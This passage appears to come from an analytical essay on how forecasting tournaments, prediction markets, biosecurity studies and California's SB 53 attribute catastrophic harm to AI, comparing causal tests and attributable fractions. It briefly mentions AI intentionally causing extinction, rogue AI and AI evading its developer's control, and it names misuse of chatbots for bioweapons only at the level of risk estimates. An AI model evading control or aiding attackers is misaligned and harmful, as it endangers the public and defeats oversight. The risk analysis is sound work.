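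| Harm caused by AI | Period | Skeptical median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of the broader harms | By 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the broader harms | 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of the broader harms | 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the broader harms | Next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

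(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

The groups look far apart in the first row and close together in the last, which covers both broader harms and a longer period. The third row helps separate these two changes because only the harms are broader. There, the ratio of the concerned forecast to the skeptical one falls from 167 to less than five, but the gap grows from 20 to 27 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 10 points only when the period is also extended to a thousand years.

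The longer period matters because the skeptics expected similar trouble much later. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. A deadline of 2100 therefore covers most of the danger the concerned participants expect but misses most of what the skeptics expect.

The size of the disagreement also depended on AI's role. For extinction that AI brings about intentionally by 2100, the median forecast was 12% among the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. For a large fall in well-being through human misuse, the skeptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. The skeptics mainly doubted that AI would be a direct source of extinction this century, so their extinction forecasts alone understate their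 worries about AI.

Broader harms are harder to judge, though. If average well-being in the year 2900 is 3.9 out of 10, somebody would have to work out what it would have been without nine centuries of AI. The researchers had a milder form of this problem with their main question. One reader complained that it missed extremely bad outcomes short of extinction, which the reader thought perhaps five times as likely as extinction. The researchers replied that they had first wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which would include a permanent dystopia, but had struggled to write satisfactory resolution criteria for it.

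### From but-for cause to coincidence

McCaslin and colleagues faced the same difficulty with nearer events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on extinction by AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Five of those questions show how much the required link to AI can vary:

| Event | Required link to AI | Closest causal test |
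|---|---|---|
| A large company causes 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, then something similar happens again within five years | A panel concludes that the harm would not have occurred without the company's AI | But-for cause |
| Over 1 million people die within a year | AI "causes" the deaths, and a panel finds that no human in control intended them | Unstated, but intended deaths don't count |
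| At least 100 people die, or the damage exceeds $1 billion | AI is "the cause", and later analyses can't blame human error or malice entirely | Contributing cause |
| A state kills 100,000 people with a contagious weapon | AI played a major role in developing the weapon | Important contributing cause |
| Institutions decline by 2030 | Advanced AI exists by then | None |

The panel in the first row can see the evidence, which nobody can do when writing the rule, but it would still need a baseline for comparison. A chemical company that uses AI for scheduling, maintenance and safety might be unable to run its plants without it. A leak would then not have happened without the company's AI, but only because the plants would have been closed. Comparing the AI with the older software it replaced would give the panel a more useful answer.

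The second question would probably exclude the imagined epidemic even if it killed 2 million people, because the attackers meant to kill. Under the tournament's rule, an extinction caused in the same way would count. The second question's third condition is that the world's response does little to prevent a repeat. Of the questions the researchers compared, this one was the most informative for superforecasters. Learning the answer would, on average, remove about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction by AI. Only eight people made these forecasts, so the ranking could easily differ in a larger group.

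In the last row, the causal link that the expert made in the interview is missing from the final question. The expert had worried about powerful AI systems "wrecking" institutions such as democracies. One part of the finished question is that an AI system passes certain tests and earns its developer at least $100 million, and the other is that at least one of five signs of decline appears. For example, a net 2 million people could move from democratic to autocratic rule, or the worldwide number of riots and attacks on civilians could double from its 2022 level.

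The answer can be yes without either part affecting the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that such an AI system has a 50% chance of existing by 2030, and that at least one sign of decline has a 70% chance of appearing whether or not the system exists. The answer will then be yes 35% of the time even if AI has no effect on institutions. A coup in a democracy as small as Slovenia would be enough to produce one of the signs, if no other country became a democracy in the meantime.

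Still, anyone with the data can settle a question written this way, while even a panel of experts might never agree on whether AI had damaged a country's institutions. The question may also work as a warning, which is what the researchers wanted, but a yes would not be evidence that AI had caused the decline.

### "Directly caused by AI" in 2026

More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is surveyed repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants forecast the chance of a catastrophe from any source and the chance of one "directly caused by AI". In both cases, a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died within that period.

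They did this for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe directly caused by AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |

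The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute calculated AI's share by dividing each expert's forecast for AI by their forecast for all sources, then taking the median.

The 67% is the share of the risk that experts assigned to AI, not the share that would vanish under slow progress. A rough estimate of the second share is a little over half. If 2% is about 30% of the total risk under slow progress, that total is about 7%, so the attributable fraction of rapid progress compared with slow progress is 1 − 7/15. The estimate mixes medians that don't strictly fit together, and worlds with rapid progress may also differ in other ways, such as having more tension between the United States and China. But it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets "directly".

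An explicit rule is an advantage, because participants clearly disagreed about what to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a smaller share rejected this and treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two people could therefore expect the same wars and epidemics and still report very different shares for AI. The word "directly" should have ruled out mere entanglement, but the Forecasting Research Institute also calls these catastrophes "AI-related", a much looser description. Some other forecasting questions avoid the overlap by asking for the principal cause.

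The panel also considered a much smaller "AI-driven" event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it does happen, has an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. The causes they most often expected were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

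With a threshold of only 50 deaths, the answer will often depend on attribution. The missile strike on the school in Minab killed three times that many. Whether a similar strike in the future was "AI-driven" would depend on what a system such as Maven had contributed, and the military might keep that secret.

Another forecast from the same wave shows how literally people apply resolution criteria. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute decided that this didn't count because the models had already been released. Under the tournament's rule, a virus released 13 months after its makers last used AI presumably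 wouldn't count either.

For political decline, the panel forecast outcomes, not causes. Of the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit currently classifies two, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more, and a 5% chance that it would reach five or more. These forecasts can be checked by counting the authoritarian countries, without deciding whether AI made them authoritarian. Estimating AI's effect, however, would require the same forecasts for slow progress.

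The panel's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. On those figures, faster progress would cause $24 billion of the losses in the rapid scenario, about a third, even if investigators could never tell which frauds had involved AI.

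## Metaculus and Samotsvety: one cause per catastrophe or several

If AI helps to start a war that kills a tenth of humanity, a forecaster could count the catastrophe under AI, war or both. Metaculus, a website where anybody can submit forecasts, asks for a catastrophe's principal cause, while Samotsvety, a small group of experienced forecasters, counts an event under every heading that fits.

### One principal cause

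On Metaculus, Tamay (2018) asked in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* whether a fall of that size would happen within any five-year period. In August 2025 the forecast was 35%. The questions in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* are about what would cause such a catastrophe. A catastrophe counts under AI if it results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". By June 2026, 468 people had answered, and the forecast for AI was 25%. Metaculus multiplies the two figures to get the risk from each cause. For AI, this is 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9% by 2100.

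The question's title is narrower than its criterion because it refers to an AI "failure-mode". In the imagined epidemic, the chatbot does what the attackers want, so it is debatable whether anything failed. The epidemic could still meet the criterion if it were large enough and the chatbot's advice mattered most.

In January 2025, the Metaculus forecast for AI stood at 36.9%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Some of that disagreement is probably about how people read the word "principally". The forecast later dropped to 25%. Forecasters may think AI has become safer, but AI's share would also have fallen if they had only become more worried about nuclear war.

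If every catastrophe has one principal cause, the shares should add up to 100%:

| Principal cause | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|
| AI | 25% |
| Biotechnology | 22.8% |
| Nuclear war | 22% |
| Other risks | 20.6% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% |
| Nanotechnology | 2% |

The forecasts add up to 111%, partly because different people answered each question. Only 33 forecasters answered the one on "other risks", which Tamay added in 2021, while 77 answered the Metaculus question on natural pandemics. The forecasts also come from different months. The Metaculus figure for nuclear war is from June 2025, and the one for biotechnology is from November 2025. Another possible reason is that the categories overlap in people's minds. Someone who expects an AI-designed virus might call AI the principal cause when answering one question and biotechnology when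 answering another.

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", the shares were about 30% for slow progress and 67% for rapid progress. It's impossible to tell how much of the difference from 25% comes from the wording, because the people and the assumptions about progress also differed.

### Every cause that fits

In October 2024, seven Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance that each of 16 calamities would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Under their rule, an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war counts three times, under AI, biological weapons and the world war. (It should really count four times, because war in general has its own row.) These are the largest risks, plus biological weapons:

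| Calamity | Chance within ten years | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| Third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |

The six estimates for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined them with a geometric mean of the odds, which came to about 10%. An ordinary average would have been 17%.

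One forecaster put the chance of a million deaths due to AI at 40%, the top of the range. They based this on a 40% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within ten years, and put the chance of that many deaths at 70% with superintelligence and 20% without it. This forecaster assumed that AI-powered wars counted. Another thought war was fairly likely, in large part because of superintelligence, but was "not sure whether AI-caused wars count" under AI.

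So the range of 1% to 40% reflects disagreement about both the future and what the row covers. Samotsvety's rule allows an event to count twice, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much AI must be involved before an event counts under AI. A war in which AI steers some of the drones might or might not qualify.

The most useful figures for AI's effect on war are in a comment in the section on war. A forecaster put the chance of a war this deadly at about 60% if superintelligence arrives, because it would be destabilizing, and about 25% if it doesn't. With a 40% chance of superintelligence, the overall risk is 39%. If the risk would be 25% in a world that never built superintelligence, then superintelligence accounts for more than a third of the total, or 14 percentage points, a figure that appears in neither the row for AI nor the row for war.

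### What happens to the totals

In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely catastrophes, ten are cases where an AI system turns on people, 30 are wars and 60 are epidemics. AI is a but-for cause of ten of the wars and ten of the epidemics, but not the principal cause of any of those 20.

| Rule | AI | War | Epidemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principal cause | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Every cause that fits | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

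War looks three times as dangerous as AI under the principal-cause rule, but equally dangerous under the overlapping rule. Removing AI would prevent 30 catastrophes, and the principal-cause rule leaves out 20 of them. But the overlapping counts can't be added together, for the same reason that smoking's and asbestos's shares of lung cancer can't.

Samotsvety's table has this problem. Two of its rows, a third world war and an American civil war, are already counted under war. The chances in the other rows add up to about 85%, which would be the chance of at least one calamity if no two ever happened in the same decade. If the smaller risks came only in decades that also had a huge war, the chance would be 23%. The table doesn't give the overlaps, so the chance could be anywhere between these two figures.

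Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey with the same difficulty. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, and the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A single disaster could easily involve several of these risks. At 10% each, the 18 add up to 180%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together.

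### Splitting the overlap

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, avoids double counting. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the risk. The study of heatwaves and fossil fuel producers used the same kind of averaging.

Suppose cause A is AI that can help design a virus, and cause B is companies that sell genetic material without checking orders. The risk of an epidemic is 1% with neither cause, 2% with only A, 3% with only B and 10% with both. Removing A would cut the risk from 10% to 3%, a drop of seven percentage points. Removing B would cut it from 10% to 2%, a drop of eight. These drops sum to 15 points, although the two causes together add only nine points to the risk.

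| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 8 |
| B, then A | 7 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 4 | 5 |

The shares add up to nine. We can also get them by noting that A adds one point by itself, B adds two, and the other six require both. The Shapley value splits those six equally between A and B. For the insulators in the 1979 study who smoked, this method would attribute 54% of lung cancer deaths to smoking and 44% to asbestos.

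Shares like these are reasonable for dividing a bill. If AI developers and sellers of genetic material had to pay for $9 billion of epidemic preparation, the developers could pay $4 billion and the sellers $5 billion. Such shares also suit a chart in which the risks have to add up to a total.

Shapley shares are a bad guide to what to fix. Suppose a government will pay $1 billion for each percentage point of risk it removes, and each cause costs $6 billion to remove. Neither project is worth it by the Shapley shares, although removing A alone would save seven points and removing B alone would save eight. Those but-for figures would justify both projects, but doing both would cost $12 billion and save only nine points. The best choice is to remove only B, because removing A as well would save just one more point.

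The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose A is a chatbot and a separate design program, and neither adds any risk without the other. If we count them as two causes, each gets 2.5 points and B gets four. AI's total share rises from four to five and now exceeds B's, although nothing about the epidemic has changed. A company could therefore reduce its own share by arguing that its supplier should count as two causes.

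Someone also has to estimate the risk for every combination of causes. Two causes require four estimates, but ten require 1,024, and most of those would be for combinations that nobody has observed.

### Manifold's exclusions

On Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, users write their own questions and decide how to resolve them. Many of these questions are about AI disasters, and they differ in what they leave out.

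Misuse is the hardest case. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* also covers incidents that kill 100 people, and it includes a but-for test. The question's creator then added that a disaster counts if a human orders it and the AI plans it, but not if the AI is only a "research assistant". Terrorists using ChatGPT to build a bomb would count if ChatGPT invented a new and much more powerful kind, but not if they could have followed a manual. The imagined epidemic falls between these cases because the chatbot was only an assistant, but the attackers were stuck without it.

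Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* includes misuse if an official report or a major news organization calls AI a primary cause. It excludes diffuse effects, such as a recommendation system that radicalizes people, unless an investigation attributes a specific death toll to the system. Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar would probably not have qualified.

Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* excludes cases where an AI system correctly follows an authorized person's orders. An army could therefore kill millions of people using targets selected by AI, and those deaths would not count if commanders had approved the strikes and the software worked.

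Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* requires behavior that the operators could not reasonably have predicted, and excludes cases where they knew of the risk and ignored it. Oddly, if a company published a detailed warning about a fault and released the model anyway, the resulting deaths wouldn't count.

The questions differ on which market losses count. The $1 billion question excludes temporary crashes that soon recover, such as the flash crash of 2010. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, about damages of over $100 million in 2026, includes "economic harm from market disruptions". It also defines loss of control broadly enough to include an AI system operating in ways its developers didn't intend. On a literal reading, that could cover the hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft if the tool directly caused the loss, even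 though the thieves were controlling it.

These exclusions can greatly change a forecast. A trader might see a 20% chance of a disaster that kills a million people and would not have happened without AI. Of those 20 percentage points, eight come from misuse, six from wars in which AI follows orders, four from malfunctions that nobody foresaw and two from malfunctions that operators knew about. This trader should answer 20% if everything counts, but 4% under the rules of the question about rogue AI.

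Real forecasts show a hint of this. Manifold traders gave a 60% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2040, under the rule that excludes authorized orders. The question that includes misuse stood at 73%, despite a deadline four years earlier. Only six people had traded on it, so the difference could be chance. Another possible reason is that its author agreed to count accumulated deaths from self-driving cars, even if the cars are safer than human drivers and so save lives overall.

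Engineered epidemics are the hardest to classify. The person who wrote the ten-million-deaths question had not decided, when asked, whether a pandemic from an AI-designed virus would count. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* called it "shameful for a market maker to have big ambiguities" and listed what would matter. The pandemic would be less of an AI disaster if it involved an obvious human blunder or a laboratory with a poor safety record, and more of one if AI's work explained why the virus was so infectious and deadly.

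The last of these is sensible, but the other two don't account for a leak that needs both a careless laboratory and an AI-designed virus. The approach makes more sense as a way to assign blame, and it might match how most traders read the question.

A commenter on Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* thought the most likely way for it to resolve yes was somebody using AI to create a pandemic, then asked, "Would that even count?" If not, the forecast leaves out the scenario the commenter considered most likely.

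### Treating existential risk as one category

One response is to stop sorting catastrophes by cause. The online post *Existential Risk is a single category* argues that existential risk is the probability of certain outcomes, regardless of their cause. In its example, nuclear weapons lead to a partial collapse of civilization, and an extremist group then ends the world with an engineered virus. According to the post, whether this belongs under nuclear weapons or bioterrorism is neither well defined nor important, and what matters is how much each factor adds to the total risk.

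The post recommends judging any intervention by its effect on that total. Somebody working on climate change should therefore ask how much their work changes the chance that the world ends at all, including through wars that a hotter climate makes more likely, rather than how likely climate change is to be the recognizable main cause.

A commenter objected that this assumed the work could only help. A climate policy that slows economic growth might leave societies less able to cope with other shocks, and so raise the total risk. The post's author agreed that the wording should allow for harm, but saw the example as support for using total risk. Someone who looked only at risk from climate change would count such a policy as a success and miss the rise in total risk.

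The commenter also argued that science works by isolating factors, and that direct effects are much easier to reason about than indirect ones. The author replied that people could still study factors separately, as long as they didn't ignore part of a factor's effect. The commenter thought it was a delusion to expect anyone to look more than 50 years ahead without leaving out such effects.

The post is right about decisions, because a safeguard that stops a chatbot from helping attackers but also delays a vaccine should be judged on both effects, whichever category they fall under. The commenter is right that nobody can trace all the effects, and a single number for total risk can hide which ones a forecaster left out. A court also couldn't determine who should pay from the total alone. Categories have practical uses that the post doesn't mention, since people who monitor pathogens need different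 skills from those who negotiate arms treaties.

Forecasters can make the task more manageable by estimating how a single change would affect the total risk of catastrophe. For example, they could estimate that risk with and without a rule requiring every seller of genetic material to check its orders, then take the difference. They would not have to decide whether the catastrophes the rule prevented were "due to AI", but they would have to say what else the rule would change, such as whether attackers would turn to other suppliers.

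## AI-assisted epidemics: forecasting the change in risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study that compared the total risk of an epidemic with and without a single change in AI. Researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Participants then answered the same question under 13 assumptions about what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do by early 2026. Some questions also assumed new safeguards.

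| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies keep their most advanced models under their own control and stop users from tricking those models into giving dangerous answers, and large economies require sellers of genetic material to check customers and orders.

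The generalists' results were similar. Summing up both groups, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent AI capabilities could make such an epidemic two to five times as likely. That corresponds to an attributable fraction of 50% to 80%.

For the median expert, the virology test gives 1 − 0.3/1.5, or 80%. Suppose an epidemic of this kind then happens in 2028. If the estimates are right, and AI never prevents an epidemic that would otherwise occur, there is an 80% chance that this one needed the AI. (The chance that AI contributed could be higher if AI mostly brings epidemics forward, as with radiation in the example of the soldiers.)

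The 80% applies only until investigators find out more, and it is an average over different kinds of human-caused epidemic, including laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Suppose accidents account for 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points and AI has no effect on them. The fraction is then zero for accidents and 1 − 0.2/1.4, or 86%, for deliberate attacks.

### Two problems with the baseline

The 0.3% is too high for p0 because the experts made that forecast with no assumption about AI, so it already includes some chance that a model would pass the test in time. Suppose an expert thought this 10% likely. Those cases contribute 10% of 1.5%, or 0.15 percentage points. The other 0.15 points must come from the remaining 90% of cases, so the risk without the capability is about 0.17% and the attributable fraction is 89%. An expert who held exactly the median views couldn't have put the chance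 above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

The 0.4% forecast with safeguards doesn't show how much of the remaining risk comes from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the safeguards as nearly canceling the increase from AI, because 0.4% is close to the 0.3% forecast without the new AI capability. But checking orders for genetic material would also stop some attackers who never used AI, so the risk without the capability would fall too. If it fell to 0.2%, AI would still account for half of the 0.4%. To estimate AI's share, the researchers would have to ask for a forecast that assumes the checks but not the capability.

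### A model of lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti (2025) built a similar estimate from several smaller ones. It covers only epidemics that are started by individuals or very small groups and kill at least 10,000 people. Righetti began with the number of people who have a given level of training. He then estimated what share of them could make a virus, what share of those could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped, how many would try in a given year, and how likely the virus would be to spread.

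In the AI scenario, trials have shown that models raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and that models can help plan an attack. The number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists.

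In the model, 85% of the risk is attributable to AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates of the risk, 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, give an attributable fraction of 83%. The six experts alone gave 0.2% and 0.6%, which lowers the fraction to 67%.

The match with the earlier study's 80% is not independent confirmation, because Righetti drew on that study's survey to set several of the shares, and the reviewers had read a draft containing the report's own estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute had recommended the superforecasters among them based on their answers in its survey.

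Nearly half of the added risk comes from how people react to AI. Righetti assumes that people without a biology doctorate would be twice as likely to try an attack if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. Testing an AI model can't show whether this assumption is right. Multiplying the report's central estimates without it gives a yearly risk of about 0.7% and a fraction of about 76%.

### When p0 is uncertain

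Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% for the risk without the new AI, and 0.15% to 13% for the risk with it. How much this affects the fraction depends on whether the two probabilities move together:

| Case | p0 | p1 | Attributable fraction | Points added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 0.15% | 1.0% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Both at the low end | 0.02% | 0.15% | 87% | 0.13 |
| Both at the high end | 1.4% | 13% | 89% | 11.6 |
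| Only p0 is lower | 0.02% | 1.0% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Only p0 is higher | 0.5% | 1.0% | 50% | 0.5 |

One of the largest unknowns is how many people want to start an epidemic, which affects the risk both with and without AI. If there are ten times as many as Righetti thinks, p0 and p1 both rise about tenfold and the fraction hardly changes. An error that affects only p0 distorts the fraction much more. For example, attackers without AI might be better at getting help from colleagues than anyone assumed.

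The risk that AI adds is far less stable. If p0 and p1 move together, a court could be fairly confident that AI was probably necessary for an epidemic, while a regulator would not know whether AI adds one epidemic every 770 years or one every nine years.

Forecasters disagreed about p0 well before these studies. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares the biological forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and biological risk experts were closest on catastrophes from natural pathogens, with medians of 1% and 0.85%. Superforecasters generally gave lower figures than the experts for the other biological risks. That makes sense, since there have been many natural epidemics to count and hardly any engineered ones.

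### No ruling on AI's role

Investigators can settle the 2025 study's question by counting the deaths and establishing that people caused the epidemic. They don't need to decide whether AI caused it, because the estimate of AI's effect comes from the difference between two forecasts. They could therefore settle the question even if the attackers' chat logs were missing or secret.

It can be hard to establish even whether humans caused an epidemic. More than four years after COVID-19 appeared, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024) was still collecting forecasters' probabilities for where the virus came from. The forecasters weighed the history of natural outbreaks against that of laboratory leaks.

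Asking about epidemics of any origin would avoid this dispute but change the fraction. Suppose, for illustration, that natural epidemics of this size have a 3% chance each year with or without AI. The total risk would then be about 3.3% without the capability and 4.5% with it. The attributable fraction would fall from 80% to 27%, although AI would still add 1.2 percentage points. The difference in risk is therefore more informative than the fraction when the event is broadly defined.

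The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* does require a ruling on cause. The disease must result from "an engineered biological entity", so an attack that used AI to copy a natural virus exactly might not count. In late 2025 the crowd forecast a 7% chance of such an event before 2030, including epidemics among animals and crops, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The 7% doesn't measure AI's effect, because there is no second forecast for a world with different AI.

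### Whatever comes with the capability

When forecasters assume a test result, they also assume whatever they think usually goes with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) encourages this by asking experts to infer what broader capabilities a model would have if it could solve every task up to a given difficulty. This inference is sensible for predicting total risk, but the resulting p1 no longer isolates the effect of one capability.

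Suppose an expert's 1.5% consists of these parts, all invented:

| Source of the risk | Points |
|---|---|
| Risk without the capability | 0.3 |
| AI's laboratory advice | 0.6 |
| Other AI skills that tend to come with it, such as planning | 0.4 |
| Cheaper laboratory equipment, which the expert expects if technology advances quickly | 0.2 |

Blocking the laboratory advice would reduce the risk by 40%, not 80%. Even removing all the new AI skills would reduce it by only 67%, because the equipment would still be cheaper.

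The questions about safeguards are better in this respect, since they concern actions that companies and governments could choose to take. But they still have some of the problem, because a world where governments have made checks on genetic material compulsory may be one that has just had a bad scare.

Another drawback is that one event can't show whether the forecasts were good. An epidemic in 2028 would be five times as likely at an annual risk of 1.5% as at 0.3%, but unlikely at either. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favor 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to one. Nobody can score the forecast for whichever scenario doesn't happen.

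### Vaccines and outbreak detection

The forecasts may also leave out AI's protective uses. In Righetti's main AI scenario, a released virus has the same 20% chance of causing an epidemic as it does without AI, and the epidemic kills the same number of people. But a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) says that information AI uses to "create a bioweapon" can also help it make a vaccine. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends using AI to detect outbreaks early and check orders for genetic material.

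If early detection cut the chance of an epidemic after a release from 20% to 15%, the yearly risk with AI would be 0.75% instead of 1.0%. The attributable fraction would be 1 − 0.15/0.75, or 80%. But AI would also stop a quarter of the epidemics that would have happened without it, lowering the yearly risk of those epidemics from 0.15% to about 0.11%. The other 0.64 percentage points, or 85% of the total risk, would come from epidemics that needed AI, so the attributable fraction slightly understates their share.

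AI might save the most lives in natural epidemics, which neither study covers. Righetti's scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If natural epidemics killed an average of 100,000 people a year (another invented figure), AI would have to prevent about 12% of those deaths to offset that increase.

### A baseline that was already out of date

Most experts in the 2025 study expected AI to reach the capabilities in the questions between 2030 and 2040. But by April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. A year later SecureBio, which developed the test, tried a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It outscored every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. (OpenAI had turned off its biological filters for the GPT-5.5 test, so ordinary users might get less help.)

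The assumption behind the 1.5% estimate had therefore come true before the researchers published it. Most of the experts who estimated the risk at 0.3% thought this threshold was at least five years away. Taken literally, their answers now imply a risk of 1.5% for 2028 rather than 0.3%, less any reduction from safeguards.

A newer survey doesn't show that jump. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists made after models had passed the test. The forecasters' median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so comparing medians from two different panels is risky. Still, one would expect this result if the first panel's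 1.5% had included much more than the effect of a test score.

The new survey accompanied a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models from the summer of 2025. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group. The median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%, respectively.

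After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median forecast for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the result involved so few people. With groups of roughly equal size, the percentages in that result come to about five people in one group and four in the other, which is too few to rule out a useful amount of help from AI.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if only 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half succeeded. With the first forecast as p0, the attributable fractions for the other two are 57% and 77%. This p0 is better than the one in the 2025 study because it is conditional on a trial finding no large benefit from AI, whereas the earlier 0.3% was not conditional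 on anything about AI.

The forecasters didn't expect such large effects soon. Their median forecast was a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those figures could prove too low, as the forecasts for the virology test did. The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old. One remedy is to tie the baseline to a date, such as "AI as of summer 2025", much as OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. This keeps the question's meaning fixed, but each year forecasters will find it harder to estimate how well attackers would do with AI that nobody uses anymore.

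## Frontier AI laws and chatbot lawsuits: how close must the link be

Forecasters can estimate AI's effect on epidemics without deciding what caused any particular one, but legislators and courts have to decide because a duty to report or pay depends on the answer. California wrote its rule into SB 53, its September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models.

The law's key term is "catastrophic risk". The text reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.) The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical,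 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

SB 53 doesn't define "materially". The natural reading is that a cause contributes materially if its contribution is more than trivial, even if the harm would have happened without it. Each of the two fires that burned down the house would pass this test, although neither was a but-for cause.

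### Public information and other software

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The words "other than a foundation model" largely solve the problem of the five interchangeable chatbots. A company can't excuse its chatbot by saying the other four provide the same information, because the comparison is with sources such as textbooks, websites and search engines.

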